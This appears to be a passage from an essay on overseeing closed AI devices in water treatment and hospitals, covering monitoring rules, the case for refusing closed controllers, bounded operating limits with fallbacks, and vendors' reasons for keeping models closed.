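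Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* gives 1 October 2028 as the date when the first monitoring duties become enforceable, at grid control centres. A year later, a second version of the standard, which US regulators approved in August 2026, replaces the first and extends monitoring to systems such as firewalls and building-access servers. The last duties begin on 1 October 2031. Dragos, which sells monitoring products, found adequate network monitoring in only 46% of the industrial environments it assessed.

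In medicine, the FDA relies mainly on manufacturers to monitor AI devices after sale. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that they plan how to do this, and in September 2025 it asked the public for practical ways to measure performance in use. Neither document is binding. Manufacturers can get advance approval for planned changes to a model, so a hospital's device may change without a new FDA review each time.

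US hospitals are legally required to report deaths that a device may have caused or contributed to, and to tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. This requirement doesn't give hospitals access to the AI. Reporting also depends on someone connecting the harm to the device, which is unlikely if software has removed a faint lesion from a scan.

### The argument for refusing closed AI

Since these rules provide so little access, an operator may have to decide whether to use a closed AI at all. The argument against using one for a critical process has four premises:

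1. The operator is responsible for the harm that the process can cause.
2. It must therefore be able to notice a dangerous fault and stop it in time, and the worse the possible harm, the more reliably it must do so.
3. A good safety record is no substitute, because the vendor can change the model and rare conditions can expose an old fault.
4. With this particular device, the operator cannot notice and stop dangerous faults reliably enough.

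This AI should therefore not control the process. CISA and its partners support much of this reasoning. They say that people are ultimately responsible for safety and warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. But they do not tell operators to reject every closed device.

Responsibility is often shared, as in the Tesla verdict, but an operator still has a duty to prevent accidents even if it can pass on some of the cost. The claim about safety records is more open to dispute. Doctors prescribe some medicines without fully understanding how they work, because large trials have shown that they do work. A long safety record could justify similar trust in a frozen model, but a model that changes every month would need new evidence after each change.

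Whether the fourth premise is true depends on the device. The plant can measure the chlorine, cap the dose and switch to a fallback controller, so the premise is false for a large overdose. It is much more plausible for a vehicle whose AI and brakes share a sealed unit.

### When the closed device may be safer

The main objection is that the alternative to a closed device may cause more harm. Suppose the closed controller commands a dangerous dose once every 20 years on average, and the plant's outside checks stop half of these doses, so one gets through every 40 years. A simpler controller, which engineers can inspect completely, commands a dangerous dose every two years, and the plant stops 90% of them, so one gets through every 20 years. The closed device then lets through half as many dangerous doses, even though the plant stops a smaller share of them.

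The closed controller's rate of dangerous errors is hard to establish. Being 95% confident that it makes one less than once in 20 years would take about 60 years of operation without one. Sixty similar plants could supply this in a year if they all ran the same version and would have recognised a dangerous dose. Only the vendor is likely to have all those records, so an operator that accepts a closed device because it performs better should ask for results from the vendor's other customers, including the failures.

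Removing an installed device has its own risks. Engineers may have to interrupt treatment, the replacement may contain new faults, and staff who have relied on AI may have lost the skill to dose by hand. These are good reasons to switch gradually. The plant could run the replacement alongside the AI for a season and compare their doses before switching. The risks of removal are a weaker argument for buying another closed device, because that device has not been installed yet.

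Outside checks may also be enough for a narrow task. The plant does not need to understand the controller's every decision if it can keep the chlorine within safe limits regardless. It could let the AI adjust the dose between 1.8 and 2.2 milligrams per litre, and have the fallback controller or an engineer handle anything outside that range. This would lose some of the AI's benefit after a storm, when the right dose might be 3, but a hidden fault could do much less damage. A hospital has no comparable limit to set for its MRI scanner.

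### The vendors' case

Vendors have legitimate reasons for keeping devices closed. A trained model can be the most valuable part of a product, and a competitor could copy it. An attacker with a copy could search for inputs that cause dangerous outputs. Customers who changed the software could also create thousands of versions that the vendor had not tested and regulators had not approved. If a modified device failed, it would be hard to tell whether the vendor or the customer was at fault.

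These are strong reasons to withhold a model's weights and to stop customers from installing their own software, but much weaker reasons to withhold a version number or notice of an update, which reveal almost nothing about how the model works. A log of readings and doses reveals more, because a competitor with enough examples could train an imitation. But the plant can already record both from outside the device, so the vendor would gain little by refusing to provide the log, and it could ask the plant to keep the log confidential.

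The case for certified configurations also limits vendors, because if adding a small logging program creates enough uncertainty about a device to require new tests, replacing its model should require them too. A vendor can fairly object that a device with its AI switched off is another configuration to test and support. But GE HealthCare sells AIR Recon DL as an optional feature, so at least some vendors can support a product both with and without its AI.
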